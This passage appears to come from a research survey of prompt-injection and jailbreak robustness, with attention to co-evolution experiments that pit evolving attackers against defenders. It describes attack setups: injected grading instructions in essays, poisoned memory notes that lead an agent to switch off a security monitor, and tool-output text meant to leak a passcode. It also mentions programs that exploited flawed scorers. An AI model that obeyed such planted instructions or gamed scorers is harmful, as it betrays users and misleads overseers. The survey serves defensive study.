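Comparing only models that can all do the ordinary tasks also reduces the effect of competence. In an appendix to *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on simple prompts in which injected text replaced ordinary data. Four of the Qwen2.5 models reached at least 90% accuracy on clean prompts.

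| Model | Accuracy on clean prompts | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 91.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 100% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 27.1% |

The attack success rate was somewhat higher for the two larger Qwen2.5 models than for the two smaller ones, but it did not rise steadily with size. The largest model was compressed to fit on the available hardware, which may have affected its result. The difference between families was larger than any difference within Qwen2.5. Llama 3.1 8B is close in size to Qwen2.5 7B and had the same accuracy, but its attack success rate was about 20 points lower. Yu and colleagues conclude that size alone does not explain vulnerability, and suggest differences in training and prompt format as possible causes.

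Matching on accuracy means the test cannot rank four of these five models by capability, because all four answered every clean prompt correctly. The results show how size relates to vulnerability among models that are all competent at easy tasks, but they give little evidence of how the ability to do harder tasks affects vulnerability.

### Why released models cannot isolate capability

Safety training usually differs between successive models from one developer, as well as between companies. Suppose greater capability alone raises the attack success rate by 8 points and better safety training lowers it by 15. Outsiders would see a fall of 7 points and might conclude that capability makes models more robust. If the developer had put less work into safety and the training lowered the rate by only 3 points, outsiders would see a rise of 5, and the same increase in capability would appear to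 make models less robust.

GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 completed the same share of ordinary tasks in INFUSE, so capability as that benchmark measured it cannot explain the difference in their attack success rates (ASR). OpenAI may have improved the safety training, changed the amount of reasoning, or changed something else that outsiders cannot see.

Using the same attacks on every model does not guarantee a fair comparison either. The main attack in AgentDojo addresses the model by name. When Debenedetti and colleagues called GPT-4o by another model's name, the attack success rate fell to 23.7%, from 45.8% with no name. If a wrong name can nearly halve the success rate, an attack written for an older model may fail against a newer one for reasons unrelated to general robustness. Developers can also train new models on published attacks, as the replayed attacks on Gemini 2.5 illustrated. Repeating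 the search for each model, as Howe and colleagues did, avoids both problems but takes much more computation.

Pythia comes closest to a controlled comparison, since its models differ mainly in size and none has had safety training. But they would make poor agents, so they cannot be used to test how size affects prompt injection in systems that use tools. A developer could test this by giving every size of a modern family the same safety data and then searching for new attacks on each model. Repeating the experiment without the safety data would show whether larger models are more vulnerable to begin with or learn more from the same training.

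## Digital Red Queen: how a co-evolution experiment is built and read

Howe and colleagues' adversarial training alternated between attacking a model and retraining it. Co-evolution experiments follow such a contest over many rounds. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) ran one in a computer game, which makes the method easy to follow. A language model wrote small programs that fight one another, and an evolutionary search evolved each new program to beat its predecessors.

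The language model in this experiment only writes the fighters. Its weights and instructions never change, and nobody attacks it, so the results are not direct evidence about jailbreaks or prompt injection. But they are relevant to whether something optimised against one fixed opponent can cope with others, which matters for any defence.

### The game and the loop

The game, Core War, dates from 1984. It places two or more programs, called warriors, at random positions in a shared memory of 8,000 cells and runs them in turn, one instruction at a time. The last one running wins. Because the memory holds code and data together, a warrior can overwrite an opponent's instructions with invalid ones, and the opponent crashes when it reaches them. Some warriors scatter invalid instructions widely, some copy themselves, and some scan the memory for opponents before attacking. The machine is simulated,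 so the warriors cannot run outside it.

Digital Red Queen (DRQ) takes its name from a character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. A run starts with one warrior, w₀. In round t, the search looks for

w_t = the warrior w with the highest expected Fitness(w; w₀, …, w_{t−1}).

The champion of each round joins the list of opponents and never changes after that. Kumar and colleagues ran this process 96 times, each time starting from a different human-written warrior. They report 1,920 archives from the full runs, which works out to 20 rounds per run. They also varied the history length K, the number of recent champions a new warrior has to face, from 1 to 10.

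Within a round, the search repeats four steps:

1. It picks a warrior at random from an archive, which can start out with all the earlier champions.
2. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, receives the warrior's code and a short manual for the game's programming language, and rewrites the code to improve it. The model gets no report of how earlier battles went.
3. The new warrior fights the earlier champions. Its fitness is an average over 20 simulations with different starting positions.
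4. The search files the warrior in a grid according to how many parallel processes it started and how much of the memory it used. Each cell of the grid keeps only its fittest warrior.

The grid comes from MAP-Elites, the method that AgentBreeder adapted, but selection here uses a single score instead of Pareto selection on two. Like AgentBreeder's clusters, the grid lets weak but unusual candidates survive, and their descendants may be strong. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, warriors reached lower fitness, especially in later rounds.

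The fitness of warrior i in a battle among N warriors lasting T steps is

Fitness(i) = sum over steps τ of (N / T) × A_i(τ) / [A₁(τ) + … + A_N(τ)],

where A_i(τ) is 1 while warrior i is running and 0 after it has crashed. The surviving warriors share a fixed reward at every step. If two warriors both last the full 80,000 steps, each scores 1. If one crashes the other halfway through, the winner scores 0.5 for the first half and 1 for the second, a total of 1.5, and the loser scores 0.5. Winning early pays more than winning late, and mere survival also earns something. A warrior defeats another if it scores higher when the two fight alone.

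### Fixed opponents produce specialists

Before running many rounds, Kumar and colleagues ran a single round of 1,000 iterations against each of 294 human-written warriors. This one-sided optimisation produced one specialist per opponent. Of the human warriors, 96.3% (283 of 294) lost to or tied with at least one specialist, and 89.1% lost to at least one. But the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9% of the human warriors.

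The 96.3% credits the whole collection whenever any member succeeds, and a collection can score well even if every member is poor. Suppose that ten warriors each win or tie against 27.9% of opponents, independently of one another. The share of opponents that at least one of them matches is then

1 − (1 − 0.279)¹⁰ ≈ 0.96.

Real warriors share weaknesses, so ten of the specialists would probably cover less than this. But a tournament entrant has to submit one program before knowing the opponent, so 27.9% is the relevant figure for them. A developer who deploys one defended system against unknown attackers is in a similar position. AgentBreeder's safety scores came from a single collection of attacks, so they could not reveal this kind of specialisation.

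### Generality and diversity over the rounds

Kumar and colleagues tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors to see whether a changing series of opponents produces better all-round warriors. They define a champion's *generality* as the share of these 317 that it defeats or ties. The human-written warriors serve as held-out attackers because the search never optimised against the collection as a whole.

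Average generality rose over the rounds at every history length, but this is a statistical trend across the 96 runs, and individual runs vary. One champion defeated 80.13% of the human warriors and tied with a further 4.4%, but Kumar and colleagues picked it as an example of a strong warrior, so it doesn't show what a typical run achieves. Ties also count towards generality, so warriors that only became harder to kill could account for part of the rise.

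A larger uncertainty is how much of the gain came from changing the opponents. A late-round champion benefits from the search in all earlier rounds, because its archive started with the earlier champions, whereas the specialists had only 1,000 iterations. A run against one unchanging opponent, with as many iterations as a full DRQ run, would separate the effect of new opponents from that of more search. Given the specialists' poor average, such a run would plausibly produce mostly a more refined specialist, but that is a guess.

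Across the 96 runs, the champions became more alike in how well they did against each human warrior, even though the runs had started from different programs. Kumar and colleagues compared the champions' source code using an embedding model and found that it stayed as varied as before. They liken this to convergent evolution in biology, where unrelated species evolve similar eyes or wings by different genetic routes. The convergence in behaviour was weak and showed up only when they pooled many runs. Their fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

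Within each run, behaviour also changed less between rounds as the rounds went on. This is partly due to the design, because with a full history a new champion is one of two opponents in the second round but one of ten in the tenth. A run that has settled down may therefore have found a good general strategy, or it may have settled only because new opponents make up a smaller share of those it faces.

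*Digital Red Queen*, a web page from Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, suggests that similar methods could help test systems for weaknesses before release. That seems reasonable, but the experiment didn't test whether the methods carry over from Core War to language-model systems. A Core War battle has a clear winner that a simulator can determine with little computation, whereas judging whether a model gave harmful help usually takes another model or a person.

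### How co-evolution runs go wrong

The oldest worry about co-evolution is *cycling*, which Kumar and colleagues trace to Ficici and Pollack (1998) and Watson and Pollack (2001). In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always switches to whatever beats the opponent's last move wins often but never improves. Similarly, each champion in a co-evolution run can beat the one before it while the newest loses to the oldest. Kumar and colleagues counted triplets of champions in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Evolving each champion against ten past champions instead of one reduced the number of these cycles by 77%. This agrees with findings since Rosin and Belew (1997) that keeping old opponents reduces cycling.

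A run can also stall because one side wins every contest. If a defence blocks every attack in the current population, all the attackers score zero, and selection cannot favour those that came closest to succeeding. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (Hemberg, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite problem in a simulated computer network. When defenders evolved against a fixed attacker, the randomly generated starting population always contained a defender with a perfect score, so the search could not improve on it.

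*Forgetting* is the loss of a skill that no current opponent tests. Suppose a defender has learned to ignore instructions hidden in hotel reviews, so the attackers switch to calendar invitations. A later variant that handles invitations better but has lost its resistance to reviews will score higher than its parent. The scores don't show the loss until an attacker tries reviews again. Old opponents also help here, because a defender that still has to face them scores lower if it has lost the skill.

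Plotting each side's fitness over time does not reveal these problems, because the score depends on the opponents. Hemberg and colleagues always carried their best individuals forward to the next generation, but the best score could still fall because the opponents had changed. They found that evolving both sides together gave lower fitness peaks and more fluctuation than evolving one side against a fixed opponent. This does not show that co-evolution produced weaker defenders, because those defenders faced attackers that were adapting to them, and a more skilled defender can score lower against a harder opponent. Testing both kinds of defender against the same held-out attackers would show which is stronger, and Hemberg and colleagues list the absence of such a test as a limitation.

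### Reading a cross-play matrix

A cross-play matrix avoids the problem by testing attackers from every stage of a run against defenders from every stage. The two examples below use invented attack success rates from runs with three stages.

Steady progress:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Attacker 2 | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Attacker 3 | 90% | 70% | 50% |

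A cycle:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Attacker 2 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Attacker 3 | 10% | 90% | 50% |

On the diagonals, which pair each attacker with the defender from its own stage, the ASR is 50% throughout both runs. A researcher who recorded only these contests might conclude that nothing had happened in either run.

In the run with steady progress, the attack success rate falls along every row, so later defenders withstand each attacker better. It rises down every column, so later attackers do better against each defender. Both sides improve at the same pace, so the rate stays level along the diagonal.

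In the cycle, the final versions are no better overall than the first ones, because every attacker and every defender averages exactly 50% across its three opponents. Attacker 1, the oldest, still succeeds 90% of the time against Defender 3, the newest. A researcher who compared each side only with the other side's previous version would miss this. Attacker 2 beats Defender 1 in 90% of attempts, and Defender 3 holds Attacker 2 to 10%. The corresponding rates in the other run are 70% and 30%, so the cycle would appear to improve faster than the other run.

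The second table also shows why a history of opponents helps. Suppose the developer is considering replacing Defender 2 with Defender 3. Against Attacker 2 alone, Defender 3 looks far better, with an ASR of 10% compared with 50%. But averaged over Attackers 1 and 2, Defender 3 has an ASR of (90 + 10) / 2 = 50%, and Defender 2 has an ASR of (10 + 50) / 2 = 30%. The developer would therefore keep Defender 2, and the cycle would stop.

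Even a matrix that shows perfectly steady progress covers only the attackers that the run produced. The defenders may have become good at resisting only one narrow style of attack, so a held-out test like the 317 human warriors is also needed. Filling a full matrix also takes many attempts. A run with 20 stages has 400 pairings, so 50 attempts per pairing adds up to 20,000, and even then a gap between 30% and 50% would only just exceed the margin of error.

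### Scoring problems in a constitutional arms race

*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from DRQ's, evolved written rules for teams of agents. Each Blue or Red team has three agents that follow a "constitution", a short list of rules in order of priority. A language model rewrites the rules between generations. Here the agents themselves run on a language model, but their attacks are moves in a game, such as stealing another agent's wood, and involve no adversarial text.

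Red was meant to become an adversary in a simulated world where the teams gather resources. The researchers first scored each team on how much it produced, how well it survived and how well it avoided attacking teammates. Red gained little by harming Blue and became a second productive team, and the two teams' scores were almost unrelated over 30 generations (a correlation of 0.088). The researchers then changed the target to Red's score minus Blue's, which rewarded damage to the opponent. They also let scores drop below zero, so that bad and worse rules would still get different scores when a team was losing badly.

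They regard the public goods game as a contest even without this correction, because its payoffs already link the two teams. Agents contribute to a shared pool, which grows and is divided equally, and they can pay to punish those who contribute little. Blue started out generous and Red started out freeloading. Over 30 generations, Blue's score rose from 0.370 to 0.777 and Red's from 0.177 to 0.782, so the sum nearly tripled. When discussing the resource world, they had argued that a true contest should push the scores in opposite directions and keep their sum roughly constant. By that standard, the public goods game was mostly cooperative, and Red learned to contribute enough to escape punishment.

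The result about evaluation noise comes from a one-sided test in the resource world. Blue's rules stayed fixed, and Red's fitness was 1 minus Blue's score. When the researchers scored each candidate set of rules on only two simulated games, Red's average fitness fell from 0.716 in the first five generations to 0.508 in the last five. The search kept adding rules about productive work, which did not raise Red's fitness. With five games per candidate, Red stayed adversarial for all 30 generations, and its fitness dipped to about 0.6 before finishing at 0.825.

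Noise can undo progress by letting a lucky set of rules displace a better one. Suppose that six sets of rules are equally good and that a single game's score has a standard deviation of 0.2. The average of two games then has a standard deviation of 0.14, and the highest of the six averages will overestimate that set's quality by an expected 0.18 or so. With five games, the expected overestimate falls to 0.11. Such displacements are therefore more likely when the researchers play fewer games.

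Five games is a sensible minimum for that setting, though the evidence for it is thin. Each condition was run only once, and in the public goods game an adversarial Red stayed stable when scored on two games, possibly because agents there have fewer possible actions. The search was also weak in absolute terms, so an evolved attacker may fail to break a defence because it is a poor attacker. A hand-written 20-line program that walks to the nearest opponent and attacks eliminated the whole Blue team by turn 8 and scored a perfect 1.0.

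### Does evolution beat independent sampling?

A co-evolution study should also show that evolving candidates works better than asking the language model for many fresh ones and keeping the best. Kumar and colleagues included a small control of this kind for DRQ. Keeping the best of eight fresh warriors produced a set that beat 22.1% of the human warriors, while the specialists beat 89.1%. But each specialist had taken 1,000 iterations, so the gap may largely reflect the number of attempts.

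*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison at equal token budgets, using logs of 600 runs with three evolutionary methods on five optimisation tasks. An evolutionary step used nearly six times as many tokens as an independent sample, because its prompt includes the program being revised and other material from the search. At equal budgets, evolution's advantage was 5% or less on 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. It was 23% to 28% on the other three, which all involved the same geometry problem.

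A larger budget would favour evolution, because the comparison stopped while the evolutionary runs were still improving and sampling had nearly levelled off. The results also depend on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average advantage on three of the tasks was 30%, and on one task the advantage exceeded 50% with every method.

The same team's *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a single run can be. On a data-transfer task, the method that ranked last on one run ranked first when the researchers took the best of 40 runs. More runs also exposed faults in the scoring. One program for scheduling database transactions scored about four times higher than any earlier result by scheduling one transaction in each batch of 100 and skipping the rest. The official scorer accepted the program because it never checked that the schedule was complete.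 DRQ had a milder version of this problem. Kumar and colleagues had to patch their simulator after model-written warriors exploited flaws in it, for example by generating extremely large numbers.

Evaluation noise also affects the design of agent scaffolds. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026; Risi also worked on DRQ) reports that, because evaluations were noisy, every automated search method tested chose scaffolds that did worse than a simple majority vote over several answers. Noise is therefore another possible reason why AgentBreeder's capability-only search gained so little over its hand-written starting points, one of which was a majority vote.

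All these comparisons used fixed tasks, and sampling might do worse against an opponent that changes. A researcher could test this in DRQ by sampling new warriors from the model in each round, using as many tokens as the evolutionary search, and entering the best one as that round's champion. They could then compare this lineage with the evolved one on the 317 human warriors. If generality rose just as fast, the growing list of opponents would be responsible for the increase, and the evolutionary search within each round would be unnecessary.

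## Co-evolving attack and defence instructions around a fixed model

Several groups have applied the alternating contests of Digital Red Queen to language-model systems, revising attack texts, defensive instructions or the surrounding code. As in AgentBreeder, the attacked model's weights stay fixed, so any change in robustness comes from the rest of the configuration.

### AEGIS: attack and defence in automated grading

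*AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) studies a language model that grades students' essays. A student can cheat by adding text that tells the model to give the essay full marks. The defence is an instruction asking the model to check each submission for such attempts.

An attack can fail because the defence detects it or because it doesn't raise the grade, so its score combines the two:

attack score = 0.5 × (share of attacks that escape detection) + 0.5 × (marks gained / marks still available).

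If an attack raises an essay from 6 to 9 out of 10, it gains three of the four available marks, or 0.75. If it also escapes detection 80% of the time, its score is 0.775. The defence has a similar formula:

defence score = 0.5 × (share of attacks detected) + 0.5 × (share of honest essays accepted).

Each iteration begins with the attacker's turn. The program tests the best attack texts so far against the current defence and collects their failures. A language model reads the failures and writes advice, some on escaping detection and some on raising the grade. This advice serves the purpose of a gradient in ordinary training, which is a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. A record of past advice discourages repetition. The language model rewrites the attacks using the advice, and the program scores the new versions and keeps the best. After eight such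 steps, it freezes the attack that scores highest on a separate set of essays.

The defender's turn works the same way, except that the failures are attacks the defence missed and honest essays it flagged. The attacker in the next iteration faces the improved defence. A full run has eight iterations.

Liu and colleagues used 50 machine-written essays for training. They tested the defences on 143 attacks by students and 100 honest submissions, all from a university course. The students' attacks were not used in training. The table gives averages over three runs using GPT-4.1 mini. The two attack columns show how the evolved attacks performed against a fixed, human-written defence.

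| Iteration | Evolved attacks escaping detection | Available marks gained | Student attacks detected | Honest work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 1% | 8% | 99% |
| 2 | 99% | 67% | 75% | 88% |
| 4 | 96% | 87% | 78% | 89% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 79% | 89% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 89% |

Most of the defence's improvement came in the first two iterations. The attacks had perfect scores by the sixth iteration, so this test cannot measure any later improvement in them.

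The human-written defence detected 64% of the student attacks and accepted 91% of the honest work. This comparison may favour AEGIS because the student attacks had all escaped detection in the course and the human-written defence appears to be a modified version of the one used there.

Whether the evolved defence is better in practice also depends on how many students cheat. If 50 of 1,000 submissions contained an attack, the evolved defence would catch 42 of them and wrongly flag about 105 honest students, compared with 32 and about 86 for the human-written one. With either defence, fewer than a third of the flagged submissions would contain an attack, so a teacher would still need to check each one.

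### Removing co-evolution from AEGIS

Liu and colleagues also trained one side at a time against a fixed opponent. The trained side quickly overfitted to that opponent, and a defence trained this way detected fewer new attacks. They plot the difference but do not state its size. The specialists in Digital Red Queen similarly beat one opponent but lost to most others.

It is unclear how strong the unchanging attacks were. If they were the initial ones, which hardly raised the grade, the experiment may show only that weak attacks are poor training material. A stricter control would train a new defence against the strongest evolved attacks, for as many steps as the full run.

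AEGIS trains each defence against only the latest winning attack, the setup most prone to cycling in Digital Red Queen. However, detection of the student attacks never fell by more than a point between iterations, so AEGIS shows no clear sign of cycling.

### RvB: repairing software and writing jailbreak rules

*RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports defence success rates of 90% on a software task and 45% on a jailbreak task. On the software task, one agent attacks a web application with ten known vulnerabilities and reports which attacks worked, and a second agent repairs the code. After five rounds, the second agent had fixed nine of the ten vulnerabilities and the application still worked. A comparison system without an attacker disrupted the service in up to 60% of cases, while RvB never did.

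With only ten vulnerabilities, the true success rate could be as low as about 55%. The attacked system is an ordinary web application, so the 90% success rate is evidence that attack reports help an agent repair software, but it doesn't show that the method protects language models from adversarial inputs.

GPT-4o mini checks each prompt against a written list of rules before it reaches the protected model, Qwen2-7B. The attacker has up to 30 attempts at each harmful request and revises its prompt between attempts. After each round, a language model studies the successful jailbreaks and adds more general rules to the list. Over four rounds, the share of requests on which the defence withstood these adversarial prompts rose from zero to 45%, and the average number of attempts needed for a successful jailbreak rose from 1.5 to 11.1.

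The attacker still succeeded on 55% of the requests, partly because it had so many attempts. If every attempt had the same independent probability p of success, then

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.45, so p ≈ 0.026.

A defence that blocked about 97% of individual attempts would therefore fail on more than half of the requests. Real attempts are not independent, since the attacker learns from its failures, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on the number of attempts.

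The rules looked much stronger against published attacks. The initial rules blocked 96% of prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection, and the final rules blocked 99%. But the initial rules had failed on every request when the attacker could search for new prompts.

False positives stayed near zero, but a language model wrote the harmless test prompts, and the loop checked its new rules against similar prompts. Real users' questions about sensitive subjects might trigger the rules more often.

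RvB is co-evolution only in a loose sense, because the attacking agent starts each round afresh. It uses the same method every time, so the improvement to 45% cannot come from the attacker getting worse. Later rules also blocked more of the attacks from earlier rounds, so there was no sign of forgetting.

### A defence that evolves inside an agent's scaffold

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, evolved defences for an agent that can use tools and remember earlier sessions. Their method, HARD, changes two parts of the scaffold, the policy (written principles in the model's prompt) and the gate (code rules that block tool calls matching certain patterns). In each round, a language model examines the attacks that succeeded, decides whether the policy or the gate could better have stopped each one, and revises that part.

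In one set of attacks, the agent's memory already contained malicious notes. For example, some notes described switching off a security monitor as a standard step in performance tests. When the user asked for a performance test, the agent tried to switch off the monitor.

The table shows results, in percentages, on held-out memory attacks after five rounds. The agent always ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and only the model revising its defence differed. Utility under attack measures how well the agent completes the user's own task while an attack is present.

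| Model revising the defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 88.1 | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 94.7 | 85.9 | 13.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.2 | 85.3 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 96.4 | 74.1 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9 | 7.2 | 20.3 |

In Ruan and colleagues' main experiments, which used GLM-5.2, the defence did not measurably reduce ordinary performance. Benign utility rose by 6.6 points, but the test had only 25 tasks, and they acknowledge that it could not reliably detect a small loss. The attack success rate is also in some doubt, because they report it as 13.9% in their tables but 6.7% in their main text.

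With the defence revised by GPT-5.5, the agent did well on ordinary tasks but almost stopped completing the user's task when its memory contained an attack. This failure did not show up in benign utility, and it meant that an attacker who could no longer control the agent could still usually prevent it from completing the user's task.

HARD cut the attack success rate of instructions hidden in outside material from 20.5% to 1.3%, but it also lowered utility under attack from 24.2% to 17.8%. When only the policy evolved, utility under attack fell to 6.7%.

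### What the defence learned from fixed attacks

HARD optimises only the defender, using a fixed set of training attacks. Ruan and colleagues used adaptive attacks only for testing. Against one attacker that revised its requests according to the agent's responses, HARD reduced the attack success rate from 36.1% to 26.5%. The reduction was much larger on fixed malicious requests, from 66.3% to 12.1%.

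Another test spread a malicious goal over several harmless-looking requests. When only the gate evolved, it grew to 97 rules in five rounds. The ASR fell from 36.6% to 23.2% on the attacks used for evolution, but only from 28.9% to 26.5% on held-out ones. Many rules matched the exact form of earlier attacks, so an attacker could avoid them by expressing the same action differently.

Evolving the policy alone generalised better to the held-out attacks, with an ASR of 4.8%, compared with 12.1% for evolving the policy and gate together and 30.9% for the undefended agent. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the gate handled failures from which the policy could have learned a general principle. A working patch for one attack can therefore leave a system weaker against the next than if the policy had learned from the failure.

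### Searching only for better attackers

*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) instead evolved attackers against a fixed target. Like AgentBreeder, it builds on ADAS, but the programs it evolves are complete attacking systems, and the search keeps the most successful one in each generation. The evolved systems reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 96% to 100% on three small open models, and 100% on some larger models, including GPT-5.1.

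These figures may be somewhat high, because when Yuan and colleagues compared their automated judge with human reviewers, it wrongly counted a quarter of the failed attacks as successes. Even so, one-sided search apparently does not always produce narrow specialists. One possible reason is that AgenticRed evolves a procedure for finding attacks, which can respond to a new target's answers, whereas a Core War specialist is a fixed program.

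The target could not adapt to the attacks, so the results do not show how long the attackers' advantage would last against a defence that also evolved. However, this kind of search would be a demanding test of the finished defences from AEGIS, RvB and HARD. The adaptive attackers in RvB and HARD followed human-designed procedures, and a stronger attacker might find weaknesses they missed.

### When longer instructions make things worse

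The example prompts from AEGIS became longer and more detailed as detection improved, but adding text does not reliably help. *Non-Monotonicity and Catastrophic Risk of Prompt Interventions in Adversarial LLM Control* analyses a contest with 247 participants and 29,084 matches between attack and defence prompts. In more than 1,000 cases where a prompt became longer, the median change in score was zero. Between 11% and 17% of the additions led to a severe collapse in score, and the worst lost more than half of the potential score.

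The effect did not always grow with length. Moderate additions harmed attack prompts less, but very large ones harmed them much more. Among defences, those that started at medium length had the worst outcomes.

These data do not prove that the extra text caused the collapses. Participants presumably chose when to revise their prompts, and may have done so when they were already losing or opponents had changed tactics. Testing the old and new prompts against the same opponents would separate these explanations.

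The contest results are compatible with those of AEGIS, which scores each revision and keeps only the best. If each addition had an independent 14% chance of causing a collapse, a developer who made five additions without testing them would have a 1 − 0.86⁵ ≈ 53% chance of at least one collapse. Testing each addition would let the developer discard the harmful ones, provided the tests included the attacks that expose them.

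### What fixed weights make it possible to test

When only the instructions change, a researcher can remove one sentence and rerun the same attacks. One of the later AEGIS prompts has a sentence instructing the model to report an attack whenever it is uncertain, which may largely explain why the share of honest work accepted fell from 99% to about 89%. Regrading the 243 submissions without that sentence would show how many false alarms it causes and how many attacks it catches. Researchers can't run an equivalent test on weight training, even when reinforcement learning trains both attacker and defender.

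*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) kept the protected model fixed but trained a small guard model to write defensive prompts for it. Under an adaptive jailbreak method, the attack success rate on Qwen-7B fell from 30.5% to 6.3%. In a separate test of ordinary requests, a measure of answer quality fell from 79.8% to 78.0%. Researchers can edit the guard's prompts sentence by sentence, but they can't edit its weights that way.

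The same defence instructions can be much less effective with some models than with others. Liu and colleagues tested the final AEGIS defence, which was evolved with GPT-4.1 mini, with other models. It detected 98% of the student attacks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 39% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 15% with GPT-4.1 nano. Evolving a new defence for Flash-Lite raised its detection rate to 89% after four iterations, compared with 21% for the transferred defence at the same stage. A developer who replaces the model therefore needs to test the defence again, and may need to evolve a new one.

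Neither these experiments nor AgentBreeder optimised a defended system for capability alone. To test this with the model's weights fixed, a developer could start with an evolved defence, let a search rewrite its instructions to raise task scores, and attack each version. If robustness fell, the developer could find the edit responsible, restore the old wording and check whether robustness returned.

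## Training attacker and defender models against each other

Several groups have trained one model to attack and another to defend, changing the models' weights rather than only their instructions. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and receives a score for each attempt. Training then makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely.

### The game in CoER

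In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other on prompt injection, starting both from the same model, Qwen3.5-9B. The defender is an agent that uses tools to carry out a user's task, such as making a purchase. The attacker tries to make the agent do something else, such as reveal a one-time passcode, and can write only in certain places in the tools' output.

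1. The defender reads the user's request and calls a tool.
2. If the tool's output contains a place that the attacker controls, the attacker writes an instruction there. It can use each place only once.
3. The defender reads the output, including the planted text, and decides what to do next.
4. At the next such place, the attacker sees how the defender responded to earlier attempts and writes a new instruction. It cannot see the defender's private reasoning or standing instructions.
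5. When the defender finishes or runs out of turns, one program checks whether the attacker reached its goal and another checks whether the user's task is complete.

These programs, called verifiers, inspect the record of tool calls or the final state of the simulated tools, so the scores do not depend on grading by another model. Both verifiers can report success in the same game, because an agent can make the purchase and also leak the passcode.

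The attacker scores 1 for reaching its goal. If it fails, it scores 0.05 as long as all its messages were in the right format. The defender scores 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for staying safe without completing it, and −1 if the attack succeeds, even if it also completes the task. If S is the share of tasks completed safely and A is the attack success rate, the defender's average score is

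1.2 × S − 0.8 × A − 0.2.

A defender that refused every task would average −0.2. The untrained model, with S = 0.396 and A = 0.413, would average about −0.06, so even a weak defender scores better by attempting the tasks than by refusing them.

Both sides receive their scores only at the end of a game, which might include dozens of decisions. Each side therefore has a second network, called a critic, that estimates the final score from any point in the game. Training reinforces the choices that led to a higher score than the critic estimated.

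### Why the defender needs ordinary tasks and old opponents

A quarter of CoER's training tasks (3,176 of 12,705) contained no attack. A defender trained only on tasks with attacks might learn to treat all tool output as an attack, including the information it needs.

In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in a guard model, which labels prompts as safe or harmful before they reach the main model. They trained the guard on harmful prompts that an evolving attacker had disguised and on harmless prompts disguised in the same way. The guard let through 80% of a set of harmless requests designed to trigger refusals. The figure fell to 59% when they left the harmless training prompts undisguised, and to 25% when they trained without any harmless prompts. Both of these guards caught more harmful prompts than the first, so a developer who tested only on attacks would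 have preferred them.

CoER also keeps past versions of both models to avoid the forgetting and narrow specialisation that affect other co-evolution runs. Of the games with an attack, 40% match the current attacker with the current defender, 50% match one side with a past version of the other, and 10% match the defender with fixed attack texts.

Adding past opponents helped the defender slightly, lowering the attack success rate from 28.1% to 25.8% and raising the share of tasks completed safely from 52.9% to 54.8%. The attacker gained more. In a separate comparison, attackers trained with past opponents succeeded against the original model 65.7% of the time, compared with 57.4% for those trained without them. Each version had only one training run, so a repeat could change these differences.

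### Where CoER's improvement came from

The table shows percentages for defenders at different stages of training, averaged over three rounds of testing. The attacker in these tests is a frozen copy of one from the co-training run, but it still adapts its messages within each task.

| Training | ASR | Completed safely under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 39.6 | 77.9 |
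| Defender only, against fixed attack texts | 31.0 | 46.7 | 75.6 |
| Co-training with past opponents | 25.8 | 54.8 | 79.2 |
| Co-training, then expert demonstrations | 0.2 | 76.2 | 80.5 |

Co-training alone left the attack success rate at 25.8%. Most of the fall to 0.2% came afterwards, when Zhang and colleagues trained the defender to imitate successful runs. To collect these, they had two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, carry out tasks while the co-trained attackers tried to mislead them. They kept the runs in which the stronger model stayed safe and completed the task, and added some successful runs with no attack, for a total of 5,760.

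To test whether co-evolution still mattered, they varied the defender's starting point and the attackers the stronger models had faced. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

| Defender before the demonstrations | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under co-trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Co-trained model | 9.0% | 0.3% |

Training the original model on demonstrations under fixed attacks reduced its attack success rate (ASR) to 15.0%, lower than co-training alone had achieved. Co-evolution provided a better starting point and more useful demonstrations, and both were needed to reach the lowest ASR. But the result depends on having stronger models to imitate. This attacker's ASR against GLM-5.2 was already only 0.4%, so part of CoER's success comes from passing on robustness that another developer had achieved.

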